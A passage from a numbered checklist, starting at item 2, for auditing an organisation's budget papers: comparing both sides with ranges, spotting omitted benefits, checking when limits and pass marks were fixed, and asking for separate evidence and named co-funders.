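2. Check that the budget papers describe both sides in the same form, with a range for each.
3. Look for benefits that the organisation left out because it could not measure them, and for costs that it counted anyway.
4. Ask when the organisation fixed its upper limit on p, its list of options and any pass mark. If it did so after seeing the results, recalculate with other reasonable choices.
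5. Ask what result would lead it to cut each of its largest programmes.
6. Where a project claims to serve both ends, ask for separate evidence of each effect.
7. If the organisation says that others are covering one side, ask who they are and how much they have committed.
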